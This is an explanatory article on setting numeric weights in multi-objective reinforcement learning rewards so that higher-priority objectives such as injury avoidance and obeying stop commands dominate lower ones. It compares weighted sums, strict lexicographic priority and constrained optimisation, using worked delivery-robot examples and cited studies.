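# Choosing numeric weights for reward functions with priority tiers

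## How a weighted reward chooses between objectives

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward in total. In a board game the reward is easy to choose, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most other tasks have several objectives, or quantities the designer cares about, and these conflict. For example, the operator of a reservoir wants to generate electricity, supply water to farmers and prevent floods. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to describe the common practice of adding a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power output and a negative reward for every period of unmet irrigation demand into one score.

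The objectives are rarely equally important, and designers often express this by giving each one a weight, a number that multiplies it before they are added together. For example, *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simulated car trained with a penalty of 200 for a collision, 10 for exceeding the desired speed and 1 for leaving the lane, along with a reward for moving forward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed terms and terms for distance from the lane centre among the most common parts of such rewards. Even weights as far apart as 200, 10 and 1 do not by themselves show that a reward puts safety first, which has to be calculated.

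### Policies, returns and rankings

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and their sum is the return. In tasks that go on for a long time, designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1000 counts as 1000 if it comes immediately and as about 366 if it comes a hundred steps later. Since the same policy can lead to different outcomes, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

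With several objectives, each policy has a list of expected returns, one per objective. These lists alone rarely show which policy is best, because one policy may do better on parcels and another on speed. One policy is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy beats in this way is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no objective can be improved without making another worse. There are usually many Pareto-optimal policies, so the designer needs a rule for picking one.

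The weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, is the most familiar rule. It multiplies the value V of each objective by its weight w and adds the results:

score = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the score. If all weights are positive, the policy with the highest score is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that beat it on one objective without losing on another would score higher.

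Strict priority is a different rule, under which a lower objective matters only between options that are equal on every higher one. It is also called lexicographic order, because dictionaries rank words the same way, using the second letter only to order words with the same first letter. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in which some duties always outrank others. In their view, there is in general no straightforward way to write a single reward for such a task that never gives the system an incentive to put a lesser objective first.

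### Four plans for a delivery robot

A robot carries twelve parcels through a town. Its designer wants it to avoid injuring people, obey when someone tells it to stop, keep the parcels whole and arrive on time, in that order of priority. The reward subtracts 1000 for each injury, 100 for each disobeyed stop command, 10 for each damaged parcel and 1 for each minute of delay. The robot has four plans, and for now we assume their outcomes are certain.

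| Plan | Injuries | Disobeyed stops | Damaged parcels | Minutes late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| Bump over a kerb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −16 |
| Drive on after a stop command | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −102 |
| Push through a crowd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1000 |

The crowd and the ignored command lose by wide margins, as the designer hoped, but the kerb wins. Strict priority would choose the long way round, because it rules out the crowd on injuries, then the ignored command on stops, then the kerb on parcels. Under the weighted sum, saving 19 minutes makes up for one broken parcel. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which the UK's Government Analysis Function publishes for people comparing policy options, calls such methods "compensatory" because a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor result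 on another.

With a weight of w per parcel, the kerb route has a penalty of w + 6 and the long way round has a penalty of 25, so the robot takes the kerb whenever w is below 19. Raising the weight from 10 to 18 therefore changes nothing. Raising it from 18 to 20 makes the robot switch to the long way round, and raising it from 20 to 20 million has no further effect, at least among these four plans. Hayes and colleagues similarly point out that an engineer who wants to double a power station's average output cannot do so simply by doubling the reward for output, because behaviour need not change in proportion to a weight.

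Uncertainty can change which plan a weighted reward chooses. If pushing through the crowd injures someone in only one run in a hundred, its expected penalty is 1000 × 0.01 = 10, and its score of −10 makes it the best plan in the table. Under strict priority it would still come last, because it is the only plan whose expected number of injuries is above zero.

Some plans can't be selected by any choice of weights. Take three routes that involve no injuries and no stop commands. A gentle route damages no parcels and runs 20 minutes late, a rough one damages four and arrives on time, and a mixed one damages three and runs 8 minutes late. All three are Pareto-optimal. If each damaged parcel counts as much as w minutes of lateness, the mixed route beats the gentle one only if 3w + 8 is less than 20, so w must be below 4. It beats the rough one only if 3w + 8 is less than 4w, so w must also be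 above 8, which is impossible. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) states that weights can reach every Pareto-optimal point if those points form a convex curve, and may miss some if they do not. Here the mixed route lies on the worse side of the straight line between the other two. A designer who wants the mixed route needs something other than a weighted sum.

### Only the ratios between weights matter

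If the designer divides all four weights by 1000, to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the scores in the table become −0.025, −0.016, −0.102 and −1. The order doesn't change, so the robot still bumps over the kerb. In general, multiplying every weight by the same positive constant multiplies every plan's expected return by that constant, so the same plan still has the largest return. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this in one line from the linearity of expectation, and *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) reaches the same lemma by following the constant through the estimated value of each action.

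The robot's choices therefore depend on the ratios between its weights, not on the figure 1000 itself. The ratio between neighbouring weights, called the weight gap, is 10 at every level in this case. Hayes and colleagues use the convention that weights must sum to 1. Rescaling the robot's weights to fit this convention turns 1000, 100, 10 and 1 into roughly 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009, and leaves its choices unchanged.

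Both proofs also allow the designer to add a constant to every reward. This is safe when all plans last equally long, but it would not be safe for the robot, because a bonus of 1 for every minute on the road would cancel the penalty for delay.

All of this concerns which choice is best under a given reward, but a training algorithm may respond quite differently to the size of a penalty. *TAP* (2026) describes an algorithm that rescales rewards so that increasing an already large penalty barely increases its influence.

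### Units, counts and ranges

A ratio between weights is meaningful only with the units the weights apply to. The robot's designer set a penalty of 100 for each disobeyed stop command and 10 for each damaged parcel, which makes one disobeyed stop worse than one damaged parcel. But if obeying means braking so hard that eleven parcels break, the penalty is 110 for obeying and 100 for disobeying, so the robot keeps driving.

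Suppose a programmer now logs the delay in seconds instead of minutes but leaves the weight at 1. The penalty for a stop that delays the robot by two minutes rises from 2 points to 120, which again exceeds the 100-point penalty for ignoring the command, even though nobody's priorities have changed. To keep the old behaviour, the programmer would have to divide the weight by 60 when changing the unit.

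The two effects can combine. If a run can be up to 90 minutes late, a full load of broken parcels and the longest delay together give a penalty of 120 + 90 = 210. This is why people who rely on large weights require the smallest possible gain in a tier to outweigh the largest combined total from the tiers below it.

A published reward shows how misleading bare weights can be. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator, trained a car on a weighted sum of five changes from one step to the next:

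- progress towards the goal in kilometres, with weight 1000
- speed in kilometres per hour, with weight 0.05
- collision damage, with weight −0.00002
- overlap with the sidewalk, as a fraction between 0 and 1, with weight −2
- overlap with the opposite lane, also as a fraction, with weight −2

The weight on progress is fifty million times the weight on collisions, but that ratio depends on the units and doesn't rank the two objectives. A weight of 1000 per kilometre is the same as 1 per metre, and the simulator evidently measures damage in large numbers, because the paper describes a "large negative reward" for hitting a pedestrian. The paper gives that penalty as a possible reason why the car trained by reinforcement learning went further between pedestrian collisions than its two rivals in three of the four test conditions.

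The rules for counting violations matter as much as the units. In its test results, though not in its reward, the CARLA team limited each violation to two seconds, so ten seconds on the sidewalk counted as five violations. If a bystander shouts "stop" three times while the robot keeps rolling, the penalty is 100 or 300 depending on whether the designer counts one violation or three, and that definition may be in a logging script.

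The problem also arises outside driving. In *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (2026), a program picks servings of food to hit targets for quantities such as calories, protein and fat. With equal weights, calories dominated the score because their numbers are bigger, and the median meal plan missed its fat target by up to 2.4%. Dividing each deviation by its target brought all the median misses under 1%. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) shows the reverse case, in which the experimenters made falling into a hole count for less and then needed a larger penalty weight to get similar behaviour. A weight that looks small can also have a large effect. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot on nine skill ratings, each between 0 and 1 with weight 1, and a safety penalty with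 a weight of only 0.1. Setting the safety weight to zero raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43.

Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1, as TherapyGym did with its skill ratings, removes the effect of arbitrary units. It also makes each weight apply to the whole range from worst to best, so the weight should grow when the range grows. In experiments that Fischer reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), participants who stated importance weights directly did not adjust them to the range. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) gives the details. Participants weighed a starting salary between $25,000 and $35,000 against vacation, which varied either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should have doubled its relative weight, but the weight did not rise at all. Participants came closer when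 they had to compare the two ranges explicitly, for instance by judging that going from 5 to 25 vacation days was worth a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000. Baron cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who calls this insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake."

For the robot, people would make this mistake if they agreed in a meeting that "stop commands are ten times as important as parcels." Comparing one ignored stop command with one broken parcel gives weights of 100 and 10. But someone in the meeting may have meant the worst case on each side, say two ignored commands against twelve broken parcels. Twelve parcels at 10 each total 120, so the two ignored commands would need a total penalty of 1,200, or 600 each.

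### A large number or some other device

In practice, designers usually choose weights by trial and error rather than deriving them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and asked research teams how they had arrived at their rewards. Eight described their process, and all eight had written down a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or terms until the car drove to their satisfaction. Hayes and colleagues call this process "semi-blind" because the designer sees only the behaviour that the attempted weights produce. It can yield a robot that behaves well on every run anyone has watched, but it gives little reason to think the robot will still obey a stop command when eleven parcels are at stake.

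One response is to choose better weights, and another is to take the important objective out of the weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function's guide suggests setting absolute minimums and eliminating any option that misses one before scoring begins. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, simulates a small world in which a system should bring water to thirsty people even though it earns reward for a task of its own. A fixed penalty for neglecting them can be enough there, but only if the system's other rewards are bounded and the penalty is large enough. Balogh therefore uses a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the system compares rewards.

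Designers disagree about whether to enforce a priority with a large weight or in some other way, and they take four main approaches. Some keep the weighted sum and set the weights so far apart that the lower tiers combined can never equal one unit of a higher tier. Others replace the weight on an unwanted quantity with a maximum, such as 0.02 collisions a day, and let the system pursue its remaining objectives within that limit. Skalse and colleagues optimise in strict order, first finding the policies that do best on the top objective and then using the next objective to choose only among those. Still others reject categorical rankings and treat weights as exchange rates, so a designer who sets weights of 1000 per injury and 1 per minute must be able to defend counting one injury as equal to 1000 minutes.

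## The case for widely separated weights

A weighted sum gives designers a single number to maximise, which almost every standard learning algorithm, planner and solver expects. They can therefore express their priorities in the weights without changing the algorithm. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) gives a technical reason for the method's popularity. Many learning algorithms depend on the Bellman equation, under which the value of a situation equals the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and this equation still holds when the designer adds several objectives together with fixed weights.

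If the designer knows how far each quantity can vary, a short calculation also gives widely separated weights that provably make the score follow strict priority. The delivery robot's weights of 1000, 100, 10 and 1 were too close together for its town, and the same calculation gives weights that are far enough apart.

### The dominance condition

Suppose plans A and B are equal on every tier above tier i, and A is better on tier i. Strict priority prefers A, whatever happens on the tiers below. Let dᵢ be the smallest amount by which two plans can differ on tier i if they differ at all, and let Rⱼ be the largest amount by which they can differ on a lower tier j. A then gains at least wᵢdᵢ on tier i, and B can win back at most wⱼRⱼ on each lower tier. A is therefore certain to have the higher score if

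wᵢdᵢ > wᵢ₊₁Rᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂Rᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙRₙ

This is the dominance condition. If it holds for every tier except the lowest, the weighted sum ranks all plans exactly as strict priority does. If it fails for any of those tiers, and plans with the extreme values exist, the weighted sum ties at least one pair of plans or ranks them in the wrong order.

The condition doesn't include the range of the top tier, so the designer needs no upper limit on the number of injuries. It also doesn't include the smallest difference on the bottom tier, so the robot can measure its delay to any fraction of a second.

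The robot's original weights fail this condition for parcels and stop commands, since a run can be up to 90 minutes late and break all twelve parcels. To repair the weights, the designer works upwards from the bottom:

- A minute of delay keeps its weight of 1.
- A parcel must outweigh 90 minutes, so its weight becomes 91.
- A stop command must outweigh 12 × 91 + 90 = 1182, so its weight becomes 1183.
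- If a run can include at most five stop commands, an injury must outweigh 5 × 1183 + 1182 = 7097, so its weight becomes 7098.

The robot's four plans now score −25 for the long way round, −97 for the kerb, −1185 for driving on after a stop command and −7098 for the crowd. Strict priority ranks them in the same order. The robot also obeys a stop command when braking breaks eleven parcels, because breaking them subtracts 1001 points and disobeying subtracts 1183.

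All of this depends on the ranges. If a run could last longer than expected, the designer would have to raise the weights or cap the delay penalty at 90. With a capped penalty, the robot has no reason to prefer a two-hour delay to a three-hour one. The ranges also have to cover a whole run. Nayebi's weight gaps for corrigible agents (agents that accept correction) and the Tiered Reward scheme address this problem for rewards that add up over time.

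When outcomes are uncertain, the smallest difference becomes smaller. If the crowd carries a one-in-a-hundred risk of injury, a weight of 7098 gives it an expected penalty of only about 71, so it now ranks below the long way round but still above the kerb. To guarantee priority for differences as small as 0.01, the weight on injuries would have to exceed 7097 ÷ 0.01 = 709,700, and a designer who cares about one-in-a-million risks would need a far larger weight.

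### Scores that read like numerals

The weights 1000, 100, 10 and 1 reproduce strict priority when every objective is a whole-number count from 0 to 9. The counts are then the digits of the total penalty. For example, a run with no injuries, two disobeyed stops, seven broken parcels and four minutes of delay has a penalty of 0274. We compare two such numbers by their first digits and look at the next digit only if those are equal, which is strict priority. One injury adds 1000 to the penalty, while the lower three tiers together add at most 999.

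Ten minutes of delay carry the same penalty as one broken parcel, and eleven carry a larger one. So when all combinations of counts can occur, these weights match strict priority if and only if the three lower counts stay between 0 and 9. The count of injuries can go higher because injuries are the top tier.

Counts from 0 to N need a ratio of N + 1 between neighbouring weights, because that many different values have to fit into each digit. The k lowest tiers can then add up to at most

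N × (1 + (N+1) + (N+1)² + … + (N+1)ᵏ⁻¹) = (N+1)ᵏ − 1

which is one less than the next weight.

| Largest count in the lower tiers | Weights for four tiers | Most that the lower three tiers can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (yes or no) | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 1000, 100, 10, 1 | 999 |
| 60 | 226,981, 3721, 61, 1 | 226,980 |

The tiers can have different ranges. The robot's repaired weights work like units of time, where 60 minutes make an hour and 24 hours make a day. Delay has 91 possible values, so one parcel weighs as much as 91 units of delay. Parcels have 13 possible values, so one stop command weighs as much as 13 parcels. Stop commands have 6 possible values, so one injury weighs as much as 6 stop commands.

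Designers can keep weights small by replacing counts with yes-or-no rules, but this loses information. Under a "no injuries" rule, a run that injures five people gets the same penalty as a run that injures one. Keeping the counts requires very large weights when there are many tiers. With ten tiers and counts up to 60, the top weight must be about 12 million billion, which is large enough for rounding errors to matter in ordinary computer arithmetic.

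### Boolean optimisation

Weighted MaxSAT problems use the same arithmetic. In these problems, a program sets many true-or-false variables to maximize the total weight of the logical conditions, called clauses, that are satisfied. *Boolean lexicographic optimization* (Marques-Silva, Argelich and colleagues, 2011) shows that such a problem contains a strict order of priority if each clause in a tier weighs more than all the clauses in lower tiers together. In one of its examples, three clauses have weight 9, two have weight 3 and two have weight 1. A clause of weight 3 outweighs the two clauses of weight 1 together, and a clause of weight 9 outweighs all the lower clauses, which total 8.

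Knowing more about the problem allows smaller weights. Another of their examples has a top weight of 12 above four clauses of weight 3 and two of weight 1. The six lower clauses add up to 14, but if at most three of the four clauses of weight 3 can be true together, the lower tiers can contribute only 11, and 12 is enough. Similarly, if no plan could break more than four parcels, the weight on the robot's stop commands could fall from 1183 to 455.

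The condition can also hold for some tiers and fail for others. With two clauses of weight 8, two of weight 2 and three of weight 1, the lowest tier can outweigh a clause of weight 2, but everything below the top tier adds up to only 7, which is less than a single clause of weight 8. A designer could use such weights to give injuries strict priority while letting parcels and minutes trade against each other.

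Marques-Silva and colleagues then looked for this structure in existing problems and found some form of it in 489 of 778 from a 2008 solver competition and in 214 of the 265 that were new in 2009. These figures overstate how often people had built a full order of priority, because a problem counted even if the condition held at only a few of its weights. Nearly all of the 191 problems in one class counted, but in the typical one the condition held at about 0.14% of the distinct weights. The evidence is much stronger for software installation, where a program must decide which packages to add or remove. The full condition held in all of the roughly 5,000 such problems in two test suites.

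According to Marques-Silva and colleagues, the main drawback of adding everything into one score is that the weights grow exponentially with the number of tiers.

### A reward for driving rules

A self-driving car may have to break one rule to keep another. For example, it may have to cross a lane line to avoid a crash. One way to handle this is to rank the rules and search for a path that satisfies the best possible combination, but N rules have 2ᴺ combinations, and in the worst case the car's planner must solve a separate optimisation problem for each. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace this search with a single reward:

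R = Σᵢ ( aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N )

ρᵢ is the margin by which a path satisfies rule i, and it is negative if the path violates the rule. The step function is 1 if ρᵢ is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so the first part of the formula adds a fixed amount for each satisfied rule. The second part adds the average of all the ρᵢ, which ranks paths that satisfy the same rules.

Veer and colleagues prove that a path satisfying a better combination of rules always gets a higher reward if a is greater than 2 and every ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2. They use a = 2.01, which makes three rules worth about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The top rule is then worth 2.07 more than the lower two combined. The tie-breaker, the average of the ρᵢ, can change by at most 2.01, which is less than that margin. With weights of 8, 4 and 2 and the same scale for ρᵢ, the margin would be only 2, and the tie-breaker could overturn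 the ranking.

The team tested the reward in six simulated traffic scenes. In the road scenes the rules, in order of priority, were to avoid collisions, stay off solid lines, stay off dashed lines, line up with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less. In three of them a stationary car blocked the lane. When the simulated vehicle was too fast to stop and the next lane had a gap, it crossed the dashed line. When another car filled that gap, the vehicle crossed the solid line and passed on the shoulder. When the vehicle was slow enough to stop, it stopped, which broke only the minimum-speed rule. The team did not adjust any settings between scenes.

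The planner first chose the best of 7,776 rough paths and then refined it, so it solved two optimisation problems instead of the 64 that checking every combination of six rules could have required. Planning took at most 0.1 seconds in the road scenes and 0.133 seconds at intersections. These results show that a car can plan quickly with such a reward. They are weaker evidence of safety on real roads, because the timings come from one run of each scene and the planner knew in advance how the other cars would move.

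The proof uses a step function, but the planner replaces it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, because an optimiser can't tell from a step function which direction leads to improvement. Near a rule's boundary, the difference in reward between keeping and breaking the rule then becomes very small. With two rules, a = 2.01 and the steepness of 30 that Veer and colleagues use in an illustration, a path that barely keeps the more important rule (ρ = 0.01) and clearly breaks the other (ρ = −0.9) gets a reward of about 1.9. A path that barely breaks the more important rule (ρ = −0.01) and clearly keeps the other (ρ = 0.9) gets about 4.2. The dominance condition relies on a minimum difference between keeping and breaking a rule, which the smoothing has removed. A designer can make the curve steeper or add a safety margin to the rule, for instance by requiring a larger distance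 from other cars than is needed.

### The smallest weight that works

The dominance condition covers every combination of outcomes within the ranges, including those that no policy can produce. A designer who knows which policies are possible can often use much smaller weights.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to calculate the smallest one. In their example, a simulated agent finds garbage blocking its way. It earns 20 for being at its destination and loses 1 for every step before that. It also has an ethical reward, which adds 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and subtracts 10 for throwing it at another agent. The designer has to choose the weight on the ethical reward. Only three policies can win, whatever that weight is:

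| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Wins if the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Using the bin lowers the agent's own reward by 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 and raises its ethical reward by 2.4, so it is worthwhile at any weight above 1.68 ÷ 2.4 = 0.7. With a weight just above 0.7, an agent trained by a standard algorithm learned to use the bin on its way to the destination. For the same three policies, the dominance condition would require a weight above 1.7, because it divides the largest difference in own reward (4.08) by the smallest difference in ethical reward (2.4), even though these differences come from different pairs of policies.

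Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove that a large enough weight always exists in a finite problem, provided that some policy fully achieves the ethical objective. Each unethical policy scores lower than an ethical one once the weight is high enough. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, a single finite weight is enough to rule out every unethical one.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extend the result to any number of ordered objectives. They find weights for the lower objectives, treat the weighted sum as one objective, and then find a weight for the next objective up. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an autonomous car with objectives for safety, achievement and comfort. The car's behaviour changes with the order of the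 three objectives.

The extension also shows that weights can select any plan that strict priority chooses, whereas they could not select the mixed route. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) calls the outer boundary of what is achievable on average the convex hull, and the policies that weights can select lie on it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that in a finite problem, strict priority always chooses policies on this hull.

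Small weights also have a disadvantage, as another example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues shows. An agent can take one of four actions, each with a reward on three objectives. The table lists the rewards from the most to the least important objective. The first two sets of weights come from the 2023 paper, and the equal weights are for comparison.

| Action | Rewards | Score with 100, 10, 1 | Score with 4, 3, 1 | Score with 1, 1, 1 |
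|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4, 3 | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| B | 8, 1, −2 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 2, 5, 3 | 253 | 26 | 10 |
| D | −1, 5, 4 | −46 | 15 | 8 |

Strict priority ranks the actions A, B, C, D from best to worst. All three sets of weights choose A, even the equal ones. But if A becomes unavailable, equal weights choose C, although B is far better on the most important objective. The smallest weight that selects the right policy is only safe for the set of policies used to calculate it, and a new road or a blocked exit can change which policies are available. Weights that satisfy the dominance condition still select the right policy after such a change, as long as the objectives stay within their assumed ranges.

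The smallest weight is also harder to find, because the designer must compute a large part of the convex hull. The algorithm that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of objectives. Some designers instead try a small ratio and check the result. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the usual advice, which is to use powers of a "sufficiently large" number as weights, but powers of 2 were enough to give the strict-priority schedule in the test problems that the solver finished in time.

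### Continuous quantities

The cases so far had a smallest possible difference, either because the objectives were counts or because the number of policies was finite. Quantities such as litres or hours can differ by any amount, so the dominance condition cannot hold when one of them is on an upper tier. Exact weights may still exist. *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (Sherali, 1982) covers how to characterise and compute them. *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) examines how strict-priority ("preemptive") problems relate to weighted ones and gives counterexamples. The results showing that exact weights exist cover problems with a finite set of options and linear programs, in which all objectives and limits are linear.

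In a small linear program, a workshop has five hours to make two products. Product X takes five hours per unit, product Y takes one, and the workshop can make fractions of either. The owner wants as much X as possible and cares about Y only after that, so strict priority gives one unit of X and no Y. Giving up any amount of X frees time for five times as much Y, so with a weight of 1 on Y, any weight above 5 on X gives the same answer. If the workshop has ten hours, the maximum amount of Y doubles, but the exchange rate is unchanged and the weight on X still only has to exceed 5.

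Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove a general version of this. With k objectives and whole-number coefficients, the weights Nᵏ⁻¹, …, N, 1 give exactly the strict-priority solutions if

N ≥ 3 × Δ × C

where Δ is the largest determinant, ignoring signs, of any square block of the constraint coefficients, and C is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective. The available hours do not enter the formula, whereas in the earlier results that Sugishita and Carvalho cite the weights depended on such limits.

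The proof applies dominance to small steps rather than to whole plans. Any solution that is not the best can be improved by a step of size at most Δ. In this step, the first objective that changes improves by at least 1, and no lower objective changes by more than N/3, so the weighted gain outweighs all possible losses. For the workshop, Δ is 5 and C is 1, which gives a bound of 15, although any value above 5 would be enough. A designer can therefore set the weights once and reuse them when the limits change, but the weights will be larger than necessary.

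### A case with no exact weight

The argument used for linear programs fails when the boundary of the possible options is curved. Suppose the options are all points (x, y) on a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and x is the more important objective. Strict priority chooses (1, 0) because it is the only point where x reaches its maximum of 1.

A weighted sum wx + y has its maximum where the edge of the disc faces in the direction (w, 1), which is the point

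( w/√(w² + 1), 1/√(w² + 1) )

With w = 1000 this is about (0.9999995, 0.001), so maximizing the weighted sum loses 0.0000005 of x to gain 0.001 of y. With w = 1,000,000 the loss is about 0.0000000000005, and no finite weight brings it to zero. In the workshop the exchange rate was 5 everywhere, but on the disc it grows without limit as we approach (1, 0). Giving up a small amount ε of x allows a gain of about √(2ε) in y, so the gain is about 1,400 times the loss when ε is one part in a million, and about 1.4 million times the loss when ε is one part in a trillion.

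An exact weighted sum does exist if the weights need not be ordinary numbers. *Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) contains a theorem that any strict order has an equivalent weighted sum in which each weight is infinitely small compared with the one above it. On the disc, any loss of x that is not itself infinitely small then outweighs any gain in y. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) describes GrossSimplex, a solver that calculates with such numbers for linear problems. However, the designer then needs software that supports this arithmetic and loses the advantage of being able to use any standard algorithm.

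With ordinary weights, the designer can at least limit the error. The option with the highest weighted sum scores at least as high as the strict-priority choice, so w times its loss on x cannot exceed its gain on y. The loss is therefore at most the range of the lower tier divided by w, whatever the shape of the set of options. On the disc, y can rise from 0 to at most 1, so a weight of 1000 guarantees a loss of no more than 0.001, and the actual loss is two thousand times smaller than that bound.

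Whether a loss of 0.0000005 matters depends on what x measures and how often the choice repeats. If x is a distance in metres, no sensor on the robot would detect the loss. If x is the probability that a trip ends without an injury, a robot making a hundred trips a day would cause one extra injury in about 55 years, but a fleet making a million trips a day would cause one every two days. Reducing the loss to one in a billion per trip would require a weight of about 22,000, and the fleet would then cause one extra injury about every three years.

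## The case for constraints with explicit limits

To judge whether a weight of 1000 or 22,000 was large enough for the fleet of robots, the designer had to work out how often each would lead to an extra injury. Supporters of constraints would start with a frequency, such as a limit of 0.02 collisions a day. The limit is in the same units as the outcome, so people who have never seen a reward function can argue about it and check whether the robot meets it. The weight that produces a given collision rate is much harder to guess, because it depends on everything else the robot could do.

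The standard mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. If R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

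maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the constraint limit. A policy that stays within every limit is feasible. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest return, and no amount of extra reward can make up for breaking a limit.

### Fast, Slow and Medium

Suppose the delivery robot has three policies, and its score is the number of deliveries minus a weight times the number of collisions.

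| Policy | Deliveries a day | Collisions a day | Score at weight 100 | Score at weight 133.3 | Score at weight 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.04 | 6 | 4.67 | −30 |
| Medium | 7 | 0.02 | 5 | 4.33 | −13 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.01 | 5 | 4.67 | −4 |

Fast makes four more deliveries than Slow and causes 0.03 more collisions, so their scores are equal at a weight of 4 ÷ 0.03, or about 133. Fast scores higher below that weight and Slow scores higher above it. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 therefore changes nothing, nor does raising it from 200 to a million, but going from 133 to 134 cuts collisions by three quarters and deliveries by 40%. With more policies to choose from, behaviour usually changes in several smaller steps, but each policy still scores highest over a range of weights, and behaviour changes abruptly at the end of that range.

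If the operator can accept 0.02 collisions a day, Fast causes too many and Slow makes fewer deliveries than it could. The robot can do better by using Fast on a third of days, chosen at random, and Slow on the rest. It then averages exactly 0.02 collisions and 7.33 deliveries a day. No weight makes this mixture the only best choice, because it ties with Fast and Slow at a weight of 133.3 and loses to one of them at any other. More generally, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained one may not.

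Medium isn't the best policy at any weight, because it beats Slow only at weights below 100 and Fast only at weights above 150. Like the mixed parcel route, it falls below the line between the two alternatives, since a mixture of Fast and Slow makes more deliveries with the same 0.02 collisions. If Medium made 8 deliveries instead of 7, it would be the best policy at every weight between 100 and 200. Medium is still useful when the operator has to install one fixed policy and can't alternate between Fast and Slow. A limit of 0.02 collisions then selects Medium, although no weighted sum would.

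A limit is also easier to reuse, as the example shows. With a weight of 150, the robot uses Slow. Suppose a better motor lets Fast make 12 deliveries with the same number of collisions. Fast now earns more reward than Slow at any weight below 200, so the robot switches to Fast and its collisions quadruple, even though the reward function is unchanged. Under a limit of 0.02, the robot would still use Fast on a third of days, and its deliveries would rise from 7.33 to 8.

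### How the multiplier finds a weight

Most constrained methods for neural networks still use a weighted sum, but the algorithm sets the weight. They work with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on the cost. It starts at or near zero, and training then repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy as usual, with λ as the weight on the cost.
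2. Measure the policy's average cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(C(π) − d), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size η controls how quickly λ changes.

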